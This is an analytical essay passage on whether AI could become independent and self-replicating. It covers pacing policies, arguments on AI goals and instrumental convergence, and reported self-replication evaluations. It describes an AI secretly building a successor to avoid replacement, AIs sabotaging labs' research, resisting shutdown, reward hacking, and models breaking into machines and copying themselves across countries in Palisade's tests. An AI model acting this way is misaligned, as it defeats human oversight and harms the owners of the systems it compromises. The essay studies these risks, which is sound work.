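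The White House accord of 29 September came closest to such an agreement. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

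Anthropic went somewhat further on its own. According to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, it postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, and Amodei said it would wait longer if the safeguards were still unsatisfactory. It will also wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build the next, while Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the industry. The postponement and the 14-day wait are Anthropic's own policy, which it can change.

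A waiting period between models matters more as self-improvement gets faster. Suppose a company needs 180 days to build each model with help from the previous one. A 14-day wait would reduce the number of models it could build each year by about 7 per cent. If AI shortened the work to 14 days, the same wait would halve the number. However fast the work became, a company that followed the rule could build no more than 26 models a year, or four with a 90-day wait.

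Amodei wants governments to make some of this compulsory. Common Dreams reports in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* that his proposals include independent tests, with government power to block unsafe models, and evaluators with employee-like access to the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised such access, but thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* finds that they have not fully granted it, partly to protect trade secrets. Amodei still considers a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI.

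The worry about authoritarian states is mostly about China, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives reasons to think it is exaggerated. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from the Americans, for example by training on the output of American models. If American companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese companies would have older models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. This is a good answer to anyone who fears losing the lead, but it does not answer premise 2, because a country that is a year behind may still build a fully independent AI.

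Nearly all these measures target the most capable models and the companies that train them. If they work, they will slow self-improvement where it is most advanced. They would do little to stop a hobbyist from giving an open-weight model a wallet and a server. The Sanders–Casar ban might not cover the resulting AI, since an independent AI need not be superintelligent.

### Whether anyone would want it

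People pay for an AI because it does what they ask. A delivery company has no use for a van that chooses its own destinations, however well it drives. An army may want weapons that react faster than a soldier can, but not weapons that might change sides. On this view, independence is a defect that buyers will avoid even without treaties. They can also increase both a system's autonomy and their control over it. Trading programs buy and sell too quickly for anyone to approve each order, so the firms that run them set limits in advance and install kill switches.

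The best reply is that owners can give up control gradually, without ever wanting to lose it. For example, a woman whose agent runs her online shop might approve every payment at first. After a year without mistakes, she lets the agent pay small bills, and later all of them. She allows it to rent servers from several providers so that the shop stays open if one fails, and she stops reading its reports. Each step saves her time or money.

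She could still close the account that pays for the servers, so the agent is not yet independent. But she has stopped routinely checking on it, and may no longer know what she would need to shut down. The agent would become independent only if it also had access to money and computers that she didn't, or if she died and nobody took over. Delegation therefore makes independence easier to reach, but something else usually has to go wrong as well.

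Some owners would also pay for an agent that other people cannot stop. A fraudster would like one that keeps working after the police close an account, and a dissident might like one that a censor cannot remove. Both would want to keep control themselves, but once nobody else can stop the agent, it becomes independent if its owner no longer has the password.

AI companies are delegating too. Shivam reports that people there remain firmly in control but increasingly rely on AI for parts of their research. In *AI #197*, thezvi notes that many people say they don't want to hand the future over to AI. If someone builds a superintelligence, though, thezvi expects very strong pressure to do so anyway, because the known alternatives would look worse.

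Demand also affects only what developers try to make, and they may get something else. OpenAI wanted its models to take a test of hacking skill, but according to The Decoder, they concluded that Hugging Face might hold the solutions and exploited an unknown software flaw to reach the internet. The demand argument is a good reason to think most AI systems will stay under somebody's control, but it does not rule out the few exceptions that premise 2 requires.

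### Whether an AI would choose to improve itself

Many writers expect a capable AI to improve itself because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib argues that the standard case for fearing powerful AI also applies to an AI considering whether to improve itself, since its successor might not share its goals.

Suppose developers have trained an AI by rewarding it for making paper clips, and it is considering whether to build a better version. It could train the new version with a copy of the same reward, but if the reward counts only the clips the new version makes, the two will compete for metal. It could instead tie both systems to one shared score, so that neither gains at the other's expense.

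Salib thinks that even a shared score would not be enough, because an AI may learn a goal that differs from what its training rewards. He cites an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys, where chests always outnumbered keys. When they gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest. It had apparently learned to value the keys. The paper-clip AI might likewise have learned to value bending metal. Its successor, trained on the shared score, might find that casting clips is quicker and learn to value casting. The successor would make more clips, but it would fail to serve the first AI's goal of bending metal.

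The first AI could not easily copy its real goal into the successor either. The goal would be spread across billions of weights, which the AI might understand no better than its developers do. Modifying itself instead of building a separate machine would not help, since the modified system might still pursue a different goal. Unless the AI could prove that its goals would survive the change, it would face much the same problem that people do.

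Salib next claims that most AIs able to improve themselves would recognise this danger. He rates how dangerous each possible order in which his three abilities could emerge looks at first sight.

| Order in which the abilities arrive | What the AI does | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Improve itself, recognise the risk, align a successor | Improves for a while, then stops until it can align a successor | Moderate |
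| Improve itself, align a successor, recognise the risk | Improves without stopping | High |
| Recognise the risk, improve itself, align a successor | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| Recognise the risk, align a successor, improve itself | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align a successor, then the other two in either order | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib expects AIs to gain the easiest ability first, so the most likely order is recognising the risk of self-improvement, then improving themselves, then aligning their successors. To recognise the risk, an AI must understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it must also be an expert in machine learning. Aligning a successor is harder still, because there are probably many more ways to build a capable AI than to build one with the right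 goals. Salib predicts that progress would level off at about human ability, at least if the AIs had a say. That would give people a chance to solve alignment first. If AIs learned to align successors earlier, alignment would have to be fairly easy, and people could expect to solve it soon too.

This last step assumes that the problem is about equally hard for an AI and for people. An AI that only wanted to bend metal might find it easier to pass on its goal than people do to pass on theirs, which are many and partly in conflict.

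As evidence for the order he predicts, Salib cites GPT-4, a 2023 model that could explain the risk but was not very good at machine-learning research. Newer models are much better at it. According to Global News, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. These models could presumably state or reconstruct Salib's argument, yet they help build their successors when people ask them to. This suggests that an AI can describe a danger without treating it as a reason to refuse, though it does not refute Salib's prediction, which concerns AIs that decide for themselves.

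Salib's final claim is that AIs that did not want to improve themselves could keep one another from doing so. Otherwise, competition might force each to improve for fear of the rest. He suggests that AIs could reveal their plans by showing one another their code, or could predict what a rival would do if it were an exact copy. There might also be only a few AIs at first, which would make agreement easier. They might also stop people from building better AI by corrupting researchers' data or adding bugs to their programs. Salib presents this as a way AI could save humanity from superintelligence, but people would have little reason to trust an AI that secretly sabotaged laboratories.

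The argument is weakest for improvements that don't change an AI's goals. An AI could run on more computers or use better search tools without changing its weights. Salib accepts that faster hardware is a relatively safe improvement, but argues that an AI might have to build a chip factory to get it, which people could notice, and that a system running at enormous speed might develop new priorities. However, an AI with a means of payment could rent more servers in minutes. It might gain a great deal this way before it had to risk retraining.

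An AI might also avoid the problem by copying itself. If it wants as much metal as possible to be bent, an exact copy wants the same thing and can help. Salib answers that an AI's goal will probably refer to itself, because training rewards it only for what it does itself. Each copy would then want to bend the metal itself and would be a rival. But he also says that the goal an AI learns can differ from the reward, so it is hard to be confident that the goal would refer to the AI itself. He also warns that large groups, such as companies and governments, can behave in ways that no member intends. An AI could reduce that danger by making copies that delete themselves after one task.

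Salib's argument depends mainly on the AI's goals, so even an AI that did not care about its own survival would have some reason to hesitate before building a successor. It could accept its own deletion but object to a successor that abandoned its work. The argument does not apply to an AI that has no lasting goals and cares only about finishing its current task. If that task is to train a better model, the AI would not care what that model later wants.

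The argument also assumes that an AI is fairly safe if it stays as it is. Salib himself notes that people tend to stop running old models when they have better ones. Suppose that an AI expects its owners to replace it, with probability *q*, by a model that will not pursue its goal. If it does nothing, its goal has a 1 − *q* chance of surviving. It could instead secretly build a successor that will share its goal with probability *a*. If nothing else matters, it should do so whenever *a* is greater than 1 − *q*. If the chance of replacement is 90 per cent, even a successor with a 20 per cent chance of sharing its goal would be worth building. So the more often companies replace their models, the less reason an AI has to delay building a successor.

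Competition between AIs creates a similar pressure, and Salib's remedies for it may not work. He admits that showing code to a rival helps only if the rival can understand it. If an AI's weights are too obscure for it to copy its own goal, a rival probably couldn't read that goal either. Exact copies would avoid this problem, but AIs from different companies would differ. Salib also acknowledges that the number of AIs would not stay small if people kept building more.

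Some systems might also improve or reproduce without choosing to. At Spore.fun, the software did the copying, so an agent did not have to consider whether its offspring would share its aims. A developer could similarly write a program that retrains an agent every night and keeps whichever version earns the most money. Even if 99 out of 100 AIs declined to improve themselves, the remaining one could keep improving.

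## Views on what such a system would want

An AI's goals would determine whether it resisted an off switch or, as Salib expects, put off building a successor. Writers disagree about how well anyone can predict those goals. Some think an AI could want almost anything, while others think it would want survival and resources whatever its other goals were. Another group tries to infer its goals from the process that formed it, which might be natural selection among copies or training by people. A few expect it to be friendly because it would find people interesting.

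### Almost anything

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that we can't count on a very intelligent machine to be wise, or even kind. According to his orthogonality thesis, a mind at almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. He pictures intelligence and goals as the two perpendicular, or orthogonal, axes of a graph on which nearly every point is a possible mind. A brilliant mind might, for example, care only about counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. Bostrom allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

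Someone who believes in objective moral truths might object that a sufficiently intelligent AI would discover them and act on them. Bostrom replies that by intelligence he means only skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. He uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit considered this irrational, but the man could still plan well, for example by booking his dentist appointments on Tuesdays. An AI might likewise plan very well but lack whatever makes people respond to moral truths. It might even understand those truths without acting on them, as a confidence trickster understands trust but exploits it.

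In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis, that superintelligent agents with practically any goal can exist. He starts with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal decision-maker that would need unlimited computing power, then considers physically possible agents.

The main weakness of the thesis as support for premise 3 is that it concerns what is possible and gives no probabilities. A pack of cards could be in any order, but new packs nearly always come in the same order because of how the factory makes them. Bostrom accepts this kind of point and describes three ways to predict what an AI will want. If its designers know how to give it a goal, one can expect it to pursue that goal. If they made it by copying a human brain in detail, it may inherit that person's motives, though the copying or later changes could corrupt them. Even someone who knows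 nothing about its final goal may be able to work out which instrumental goals would help it achieve almost any final goal.

So nobody can infer an AI's goals from its abilities alone. But a builder has much more evidence, including the training data and the finished system, and the thesis does not show that this would be too little to infer the goals.

### Unknown ends, familiar means

A stranger would almost certainly rather have money than not, even if we don't know their plans. Omohundro (2008) applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *The Basic AI Drives*, arguing that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will appear unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom calls the general idea instrumental convergence, because many different final goals lead to the same instrumental goals.

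*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) illustrates the drives with a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. It would win no more games if someone unplugged it, so it has reason to prevent that. If a roboticist kept trying to unplug it, the robot might kill him, since nothing in its goal counts against murder. It would also have reason to copy itself and spread the copies out so no single accident could destroy them all. Each copy would still protect itself, because it could be more certain of its own commitment to chess than of the others'.

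The robot would protect its goal as well. If someone tried to make it value checkers too, it would foresee spending less time on chess and resist the change. Bostrom thinks that for software, protecting goals may be more fundamental than survival. A program that can make exact copies of itself loses little when one of them stops, as long as the others pursue the same goal. But a system might sometimes choose to change its goals. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, mentions an AI that gives itself a desire for revenge, even when taking revenge would harm it, and shows this to its rivals to deter them. A system that had become very poor might also accept payment to change its goals and promote somebody's products.

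Chess takes computing power, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so the robot would want more of both and might break into computers or rob banks to get them. Even a modest goal could lead an AI to seek more resources. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants to make 32 paper clips. Once it had made them, it could use more resources to recheck the count repeatedly. Suppose it starts with a 1 per cent doubt and each check reduces the doubt tenfold. The first check adds 0.9 percentage points of certainty, and the fifth adds less than a ten-thousandth of a point. If checking had no downside, the AI would have no reason to stop, but even a tiny downside or a competing goal would soon make it stop.

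Efficiency and self-improvement follow in a similar way, since a better chess algorithm takes effort once and helps in every later game. Omohundro suggests that an AI that could not change its own code might build a second program and improve that instead. He also expects an AI to remove its own inconsistencies. An agent that preferred Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep paying to travel in circles without being better off by its own standards.

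Bostrom is more cautious here. An agent with reliable advisers may not need to be more intelligent, and intelligence has drawbacks. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. The drives can also conflict, as in Salib's argument that an AI would protect its goal by not improving itself.

Omohundro doesn't think the bad outcomes are inevitable. He compares the chess robot to a paranoid sociopath. He recommends building AI with cooperative goals and restraining it with laws, much as societies restrain people.

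### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this reasoning into mathematics. They model the world as a Markov decision process, which is a set of states with rules for how each action leads from one state to another. Each state carries a reward, and the agent follows an optimal policy, meaning a plan that collects as much reward as possible over time. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, so they measure the power of a state *s* by averaging over many possible reward functions *R*:

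Power(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*(*s*) is the most reward that the agent can collect starting from *s*. The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and a higher *γ* gives them more weight. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for the starting state, which the agent gets whatever it does. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as *γ* approaches 1. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

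Turner and colleagues prove that, in many such worlds, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions. Suppose an agent must choose between shutting down permanently and entering a room with three states, any of which it can stay in forever. Four different rewards can be assigned to shutdown and the three room states in 24 ways. Shutdown has the highest reward in 6 of them, and in the other 18 an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward would enter the room. If the room had 99 states, shutdown would be best in only 1 per cent of the arrangements.

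"Most" in the theorems refers to this kind of count, not to how often developers will produce each kind of agent. The theorems also assume that the agent behaves optimally, and Turner and colleagues leave the extension to trained systems for later work.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that we can learn little about any actual AI from such a count. An agent that values shutdown most will shut down, no matter how many rearrangements of its values would have made it do something else. He also replaces shutdown with Dreamland, a group of states that the agent can move between but never leave, and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland had twelve states and the room still had three, the best state would be in Dreamland in 80 per cent of the arrangements. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to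 count sheep for ever, and developers could make an AI safe by teaching it about Dreamland. A defender might reply that a sensible agent would value all the Dreamland states about equally. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will choose, and the argument about shutdown relies on that number.

Thorstad separates three claims that people often conflate: that power would help with many goals, that many AIs will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Omohundro's robot lacks such values because Omohundro gave it only one goal.

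In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, but thinks it may be of limited use for prediction. If an AI had to choose between a large sum of money and a fleet of lorries, for instance, nobody could say which would give it more power without knowing its goal. He finds the idea more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

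In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler observes that the orthogonality thesis limits instrumental convergence. If an AI can have almost any goal, it can have one that gives it no reason to survive or gather resources, such as translating a page and then stopping. An independent AI is unlikely to have such a short-term goal, if only because it has to keep paying for its computers. It is therefore more likely than a translation program to seek survival and resources, but how far it would go to get them depends on what else it values.

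### Whatever spreads

If an AI makes many copies of itself, the goals of the first one may matter less than which copies last. Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that they pass on their differences, and that some of those differences affect how many descendants they leave. Exact copies don't vary, and software can check a copy for errors very reliably. An AI that guarded its goals as Omohundro expects would presumably run such checks. But agents that rewrite their own instructions or keep separate memories will vary even if they start out identical, as Adam and Eve did at Spore.fun.

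A small reproductive advantage can be enough to make a trait common. Suppose that one agent in a thousand has a trait, such as a habit of hiding from its host, that lets it leave 10 per cent more copies in each generation than the others do. After *n* generations, the ratio of agents with the trait to agents without it is 1.1^*n* / 999. Agents with the trait become a majority after 73 generations and make up 99 per cent after 121. This can happen even if no agent wants it and the first agent lacked the trait.

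Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that selection will shape AI even while people are in charge, because competing companies and armed forces will replace their AI systems with ones that get better results. He expects the most successful systems to take over human roles, gain power and deceive people. He also argues that selfish species usually have an advantage over those that make sacrifices for other species. On this argument, selfish AI could become common even if no developer wanted it.

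Competition also works against some selfish behaviour, because a company will not keep a bookkeeping program that it catches stealing. Selection by owners favours deception mainly when the owners fail to notice it. Which behaviour spreads also depends heavily on what the environment rewards. Spore.fun met all three conditions, but it rewarded the ability to sell coins to people, which probably depends more on being entertaining than on being ruthless.

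### Substrate-needs convergence

Remmelt Ellen and Forrest Landry reach a bleaker conclusion by a related argument, which they call substrate-needs convergence. They argue that machinery that learns, maintains itself and makes its own parts without people would gradually alter its surroundings to suit itself, until people could no longer live there. Machines and living things need different conditions, and some side effects of what the machinery does would make its parts more likely to last or to reproduce. Moisture corrodes metal, for example, so a part that happened to dry out the air around it might last longer and become more common.

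The system might want to prevent this, but they think it would fail. To control a process, it has to detect what is happening, predict the results and correct them. It can do this for only a tiny part of its effects on the world, while selection acts on all of them. Making the system more capable would not help, because it would then have more parts and more effects to keep track of. If they are right, knowing an independent AI's goals in advance would be little comfort, since even a kind one would eventually make the Earth unliveable.

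A critic offered India's sacred cows as a counterexample. People could have eaten them, but a religious custom has long protected them, and machines might have a custom of protecting people. Ellen replied that cows need much the same conditions as people and provide milk in return, and that restraint among machines would have to be almost universal to work. The critic also asked why control should be impossible for every possible mind, and suggested many independent safeguards that would all have to fail at once. Ellen answered that safeguards designed for the machinery's present form would not fit what it later became.

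Neither of them settled the matter, but Ellen and Landry claim that something is impossible, which takes a good deal of proof. A thermostat keeps a room warm without tracking every molecule of air. A system that wanted to keep people alive might similarly monitor temperature, air, water and food, and reverse harmful changes whatever their cause, without having to follow every side effect. The difference in scope between control and selection also doesn't show how fast the damage would come.

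### People as breeders

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry summarises a different reply to selection arguments, which he developed with fellow philosopher Simon Friederich. They compare AI development to domestication. Selection in the wild favours whatever survives and reproduces, but breeders decide which animals reproduce and can choose docile ones. People have so far selected AI systems in much the same way as breeders.

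Three biologists and AI scholars challenged this in a paper on the dangers of "Evolvable AI" in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The journal later published a commentary by Boudry, along with their answer. The three scholars objected that people will have to judge increasingly complex AI by its outward behaviour because they will not understand how it works. Boudry agrees that this is probably true and carries some risk, but notes that people bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genetics. The comparison is limited because an AI, unlike a dog, may recognise a test and behave better during it.

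The two sides also disagree about deception. The three authors think that training already produces deceptive AI, which may soon use its skill to gain leverage over people. Boudry thinks this only looks like deception. A moth whose wings fool predators has no intentions either, but its genes spread because the trick works. He sees no such benefit for a language model, since its deceptions don't affect whether it has successors. That is not quite true of a commercial model. If customers prefer a model that flatters them, the company will run more copies of it and train the next one to be similar.

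The domestication reply mostly fails for an independent AI. Breeders control animals by deciding which ones reproduce, but nobody makes that decision for an AI that rents its own servers and starts its own copies. Boudry largely concedes this, accepting that selection in the wild could produce an instinct for self-preservation after millions of rounds of reproduction, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He takes some comfort from biology, where parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and viruses often become less deadly, and he thinks people will need tame AIs to hunt down feral ones.

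Such an instinct would take longest to appear if selection had to build it from nothing. If each generation had 14 days to prove itself, as agents at Spore.fun might have, a million generations would take about 38,000 years. But language models learn from text about people trying to stay alive, so some agents may behave that way from the start. Selection would then only have to make those agents more common. With the 10 per cent advantage from the earlier example, they would go from one in a thousand to a majority in less than three years.

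People would keep some influence as long as the agents needed their money. An AI that supports itself by selling things must offer something people will buy, so selection would favour usefulness or charm. It would favour obedience only if customers would pay for that too.

### What its making puts there

In *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) argues that AI has no built-in drive to survive, because training works differently from natural selection. Every animal descends from an unbroken line of ancestors that lived long enough to reproduce. Training adjusts a model's weights step by step to reduce its errors on a set of tasks, and even a useless early version contributes, since the next adjustment starts from it. The model's own survival isn't one of the tasks, so Drexler sees no reason to expect such a drive by default. He expects even very capable models to apply their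 intelligence when someone gives them a task, without having aims of their own.

Drexler points out that training a system to win a game does not train it to want to play often, or at all. Omohundro's chess robot behaves as it does because its goal covers every game it could win in future, and a developer could build an excellent chess player without giving it such a goal. Drexler also notes that Bostrom's argument for instrumental convergence applies only to systems that act on final goals. Many AI products now combine dozens of models that each run briefly for one purpose, so it is not clear which part, if any, would be trying to survive.

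Boudry agrees, and says that current systems sit idle forever if nobody asks them anything. But at least one agent, Conway Research's Automaton, keeps working after its first instruction. One reader of Boudry's essay also objected that agents are working on longer and longer tasks, and predicted that they will soon have fairly stable goals over long periods.

It may not matter much whether such goals count as biological drives. Boudry quotes the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios about the future of AI, defending talk of AI motives as useful and predictive. An agent that keeps blocking attempts to stop it poses the same problem for its owner whether it is protecting itself or imitating a character in a novel.

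Drexler's argument is only about what happens by default. He accepts that people could deliberately build an AI with a drive to survive, and he lists other ways an AI might come to protect itself, including imitation of people, designs that keep a goal in place, and economic pressure. An independent AI would probably combine several of these. Drexler thinks imitated behaviour is easier to change than an animal's instincts because it depends on context. But an agent that shuts down when it can't pay its bills is always in a context where it has reason to protect itself.

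Training can also produce behaviour that developers did not intend. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see. It put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another system was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one and was rewarded according to the height of the red block's top. It learned to stand the red block on end and let it fall. A third learned to cut trees as fast as it could where they were plentiful, then cleared whole forests in places with fewer trees.

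The computer scientist Stuart Russell worries about similar mistakes on a larger scale. He imagines a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs on them. Thorstad put this idea to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which rejected it on moral grounds. He concludes that systems with a good grasp of language and morality are much less likely to take an instruction so literally. He seems right about misunderstandings, but a model acting as an agent may not do what it says in conversation that it would do.

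If Drexler is right, the best evidence about an independent AI's goals would be how people made it, including its training, its instructions and, for an automaton, its genesis prompt. He does not find this reassuring, because the people who make AI can aim at the wrong thing. He mainly fears systems that become very good at giving people what they seem to want, as social media algorithms do when they hold users' attention while causing addiction and polarisation.

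### Friendly out of curiosity

According to the Interesting World Hypothesis, an independent AI would want people to be free. To become and stay intelligent, it would have to keep learning, so it would want surroundings that always offered something new. People produce more novelty than inanimate matter, and free people vary more than people under orders. The AI would therefore try to increase human autonomy out of self-interest. It would not need to compete with people, since the Sun supplies abundant energy and asteroids contain plenty of material. It would also not need to fear people, because they would be slower and make more mistakes.

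The hypothesis assumes that a capable AI must be curious about the world in general. Bostrom lists scientific curiosity among the values that a superintelligence might lack. In standard models of decision-making, information is worth having only if it might change a decision, so an AI whose goal was to count grains of sand would want to know about sand and perhaps about anyone who might disturb it. Even a curious AI might find the wrong things interesting. Television static, for example, contains more information in the mathematical sense than any film, because it is harder to predict.

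A larger difficulty is that an AI could be interested in people without leaving them free. An entomologist fascinated by ants may keep them in a glass case and dissect a few. Zoologists also study animals in the wild because captivity hides some behaviour, and a curious AI would have the same reason to leave at least some people alone. But it might also start a civil war to see what happened, or give people every freedom except the ability to switch it off.

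*But why would the AI kill us?*, a LessWrong post, compares people to horses. The number of horses fell sharply after the invention of the car, and those that remain are kept because some people enjoy having them around. The post argues that an AI that enjoyed having people around would be safe, provided that it liked them more than anything else it could make from the same atoms. In the comments, the post's author suggests that even an AI that cared slightly about something like humans might build an improved imitation instead of keeping humans.

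One reply estimates that an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone, so even a slight preference for keeping people alive could be enough to save them. A trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year, and humanity spends far more than that on all sorts of causes. The reply still estimates about a 50 per cent chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people, mostly for reasons other than indifference, such as fighting between AIs. The calculation makes an AI's mild curiosity about people more valuable than it first appears, but only for their survival, since keeping a few thousand people in comfortable confinement would also take few resources.

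### What each view predicts

The views have different consequences for how an independent AI would behave.

| View | Resisting shutdown | Copying itself | Treatment of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost anything (orthogonality) | No prediction without knowing the goal | No prediction without knowing the goal | Anything from devotion to indifference or cruelty |
| Familiar means (instrumental convergence) | Yes, if it has long-term goals that shutdown would hinder | Yes, if the copies share its goal | It uses them or removes them as obstacles, unless it also values them |
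| Whatever spreads (selection) | Increasingly, as agents that avoid shutdown leave more copies | As much as conditions allow | It pleases them while it needs their money, and may neglect them afterwards |
| Substrate-needs convergence | Parts that resist removal become more common | Its parts reproduce whatever its plans | It eventually makes their surroundings unliveable, even if it means well |
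| What its making puts there (Drexler) | Not by default, but possible through design, imitation or economic pressure | Only if its task or design calls for it | It gives them what they seem to want, which may harm them |
| Friendly out of curiosity | Probably, since it can learn nothing once it is off | Unclear, since exact copies add little novelty | It gives them more freedom, though it might confine them or experiment on them |

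## Can AI systems copy themselves without people?

Omohundro's chess robot would spread copies of itself, and selection can act only where there are copies, so both views assume that an AI can copy itself. An agent that copies only its settings still needs a company to run its model. To run without the company, it would also have to copy the model's weights, which is much harder, according to *Personality Self-Replicators*. It would have to gain control of another machine, move a very large file there and get the model working.

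*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an AI's capability to copy itself from its propensity to try. In most experiments, researchers have measured capability by telling a model to copy itself and recording how far it got.

### Early tests

In December 2024 a team at Fudan University in China claimed that two open-weight models could already copy themselves. *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*, a blogger's notes on the study, reports that Meta's Llama 3.1-70B succeeded in 50 per cent of attempts and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-72B in 90 per cent. The models worked on a machine they controlled, so they did not have to find a new computer or get past anyone's security. In a second study the team gave a smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B, direct access to the target machine, and it succeeded 70 per cent of the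 time. These models could install a copy of themselves without help, a task a junior system administrator could do with a manual, but the tests did not show that they could reach a machine they had not been given access to.

RepliBench (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, separately tests the skills a model would need to copy itself. Its 20 groups of tasks cover four areas: obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, setting the model up on new machines and staying on them. RepliBench reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, scored above 50 per cent in 15 of the 20 groups. The measure is generous because it counts a success if any of ten attempts works. A model that succeeds in only 7 per cent of attempts has a 52 per cent chance of at least one success in ten, and a program trying to spread unnoticed might not get ten attempts.

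The institute also scored each task separately and never asked a model to do them all in a row. If a model had an 80 per cent chance of completing each of four stages, it would complete all four only 41 per cent of the time. Still, the institute's scores for this capability rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025.

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which had listed self-replication among seven areas of severe risk in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), also tested later that year whether models would try to copy themselves without being asked. Its researchers gave models access to a group of machines managed by Kubernetes, a program that companies use to run services on many computers, and put the models under operational pressure. More than half of them tried to copy themselves. It is hard to say how worrying this is, because Kubernetes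 exists to start and stop copies of programs as demand changes, and some of the attempts may have been ordinary maintenance taken too far.

### Breaking in first

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, published what they believe is the first test in which a model had to break into a machine before copying itself there. In each run, an agent started on one simulated machine, and a second machine ran a website with a planted security flaw. A single instruction told the agent to break into the second machine, find a login, and install a model and the agent software there. The run counted as a success if the installed model answered requests.

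The open-weight models copied themselves. The closed models had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model, instead.

| Model doing the work | Model it installed | Working copies, leaving out refusals | Success rate, leaving out refusals | Success rate, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 | 81% | 72% |
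| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |

Only the Qwen models reproduced themselves. The 81 per cent for Opus 4.6 measures its skill at installing another model. To copy itself, it would first have to steal its own weights from Anthropic. An agent that cared about a task and not about its own identity might instead install a Qwen model and pass on its instructions. But the Qwen model might not pursue the same goal, which is the problem Salib describes.

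The comparison between GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B, both at 33 per cent, is rough. With so few runs, the true rates could easily differ by ten percentage points or more. The closed models also did the whole job with one agent, whereas the Qwen agents handed the copying to a second agent so that neither would run out of working memory.

Getting the copy to run was often harder than breaking in. Claude Opus 4.5 took full control of the target in all 37 runs in which it did not refuse. It transferred the weights in 32 of them, but only six of the copies answered a request. Opus 4.6, released three months later, rarely had trouble getting the copy to run.

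Air and colleagues next tested whether the copies could make copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada with one instruction. It broke into a machine in the United States and started a copy there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland then spread to a machine in India. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. The researchers then stopped the experiment, although the last copy was ready to continue.

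That was a single demonstration, and success rates in the simulated runs were much lower. Air and colleagues tested each hop of Qwen3.5-122B separately. Excluding refusals, 19 per cent of runs succeeded at the first hop, 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third. If each copy had only one attempt, the chance of three successful hops in a row would be about one in a thousand. At the third hop, Qwen refused the task in 327 of 421 runs, so a copy may refuse a task that its parent carried out, even though it has the same weights.

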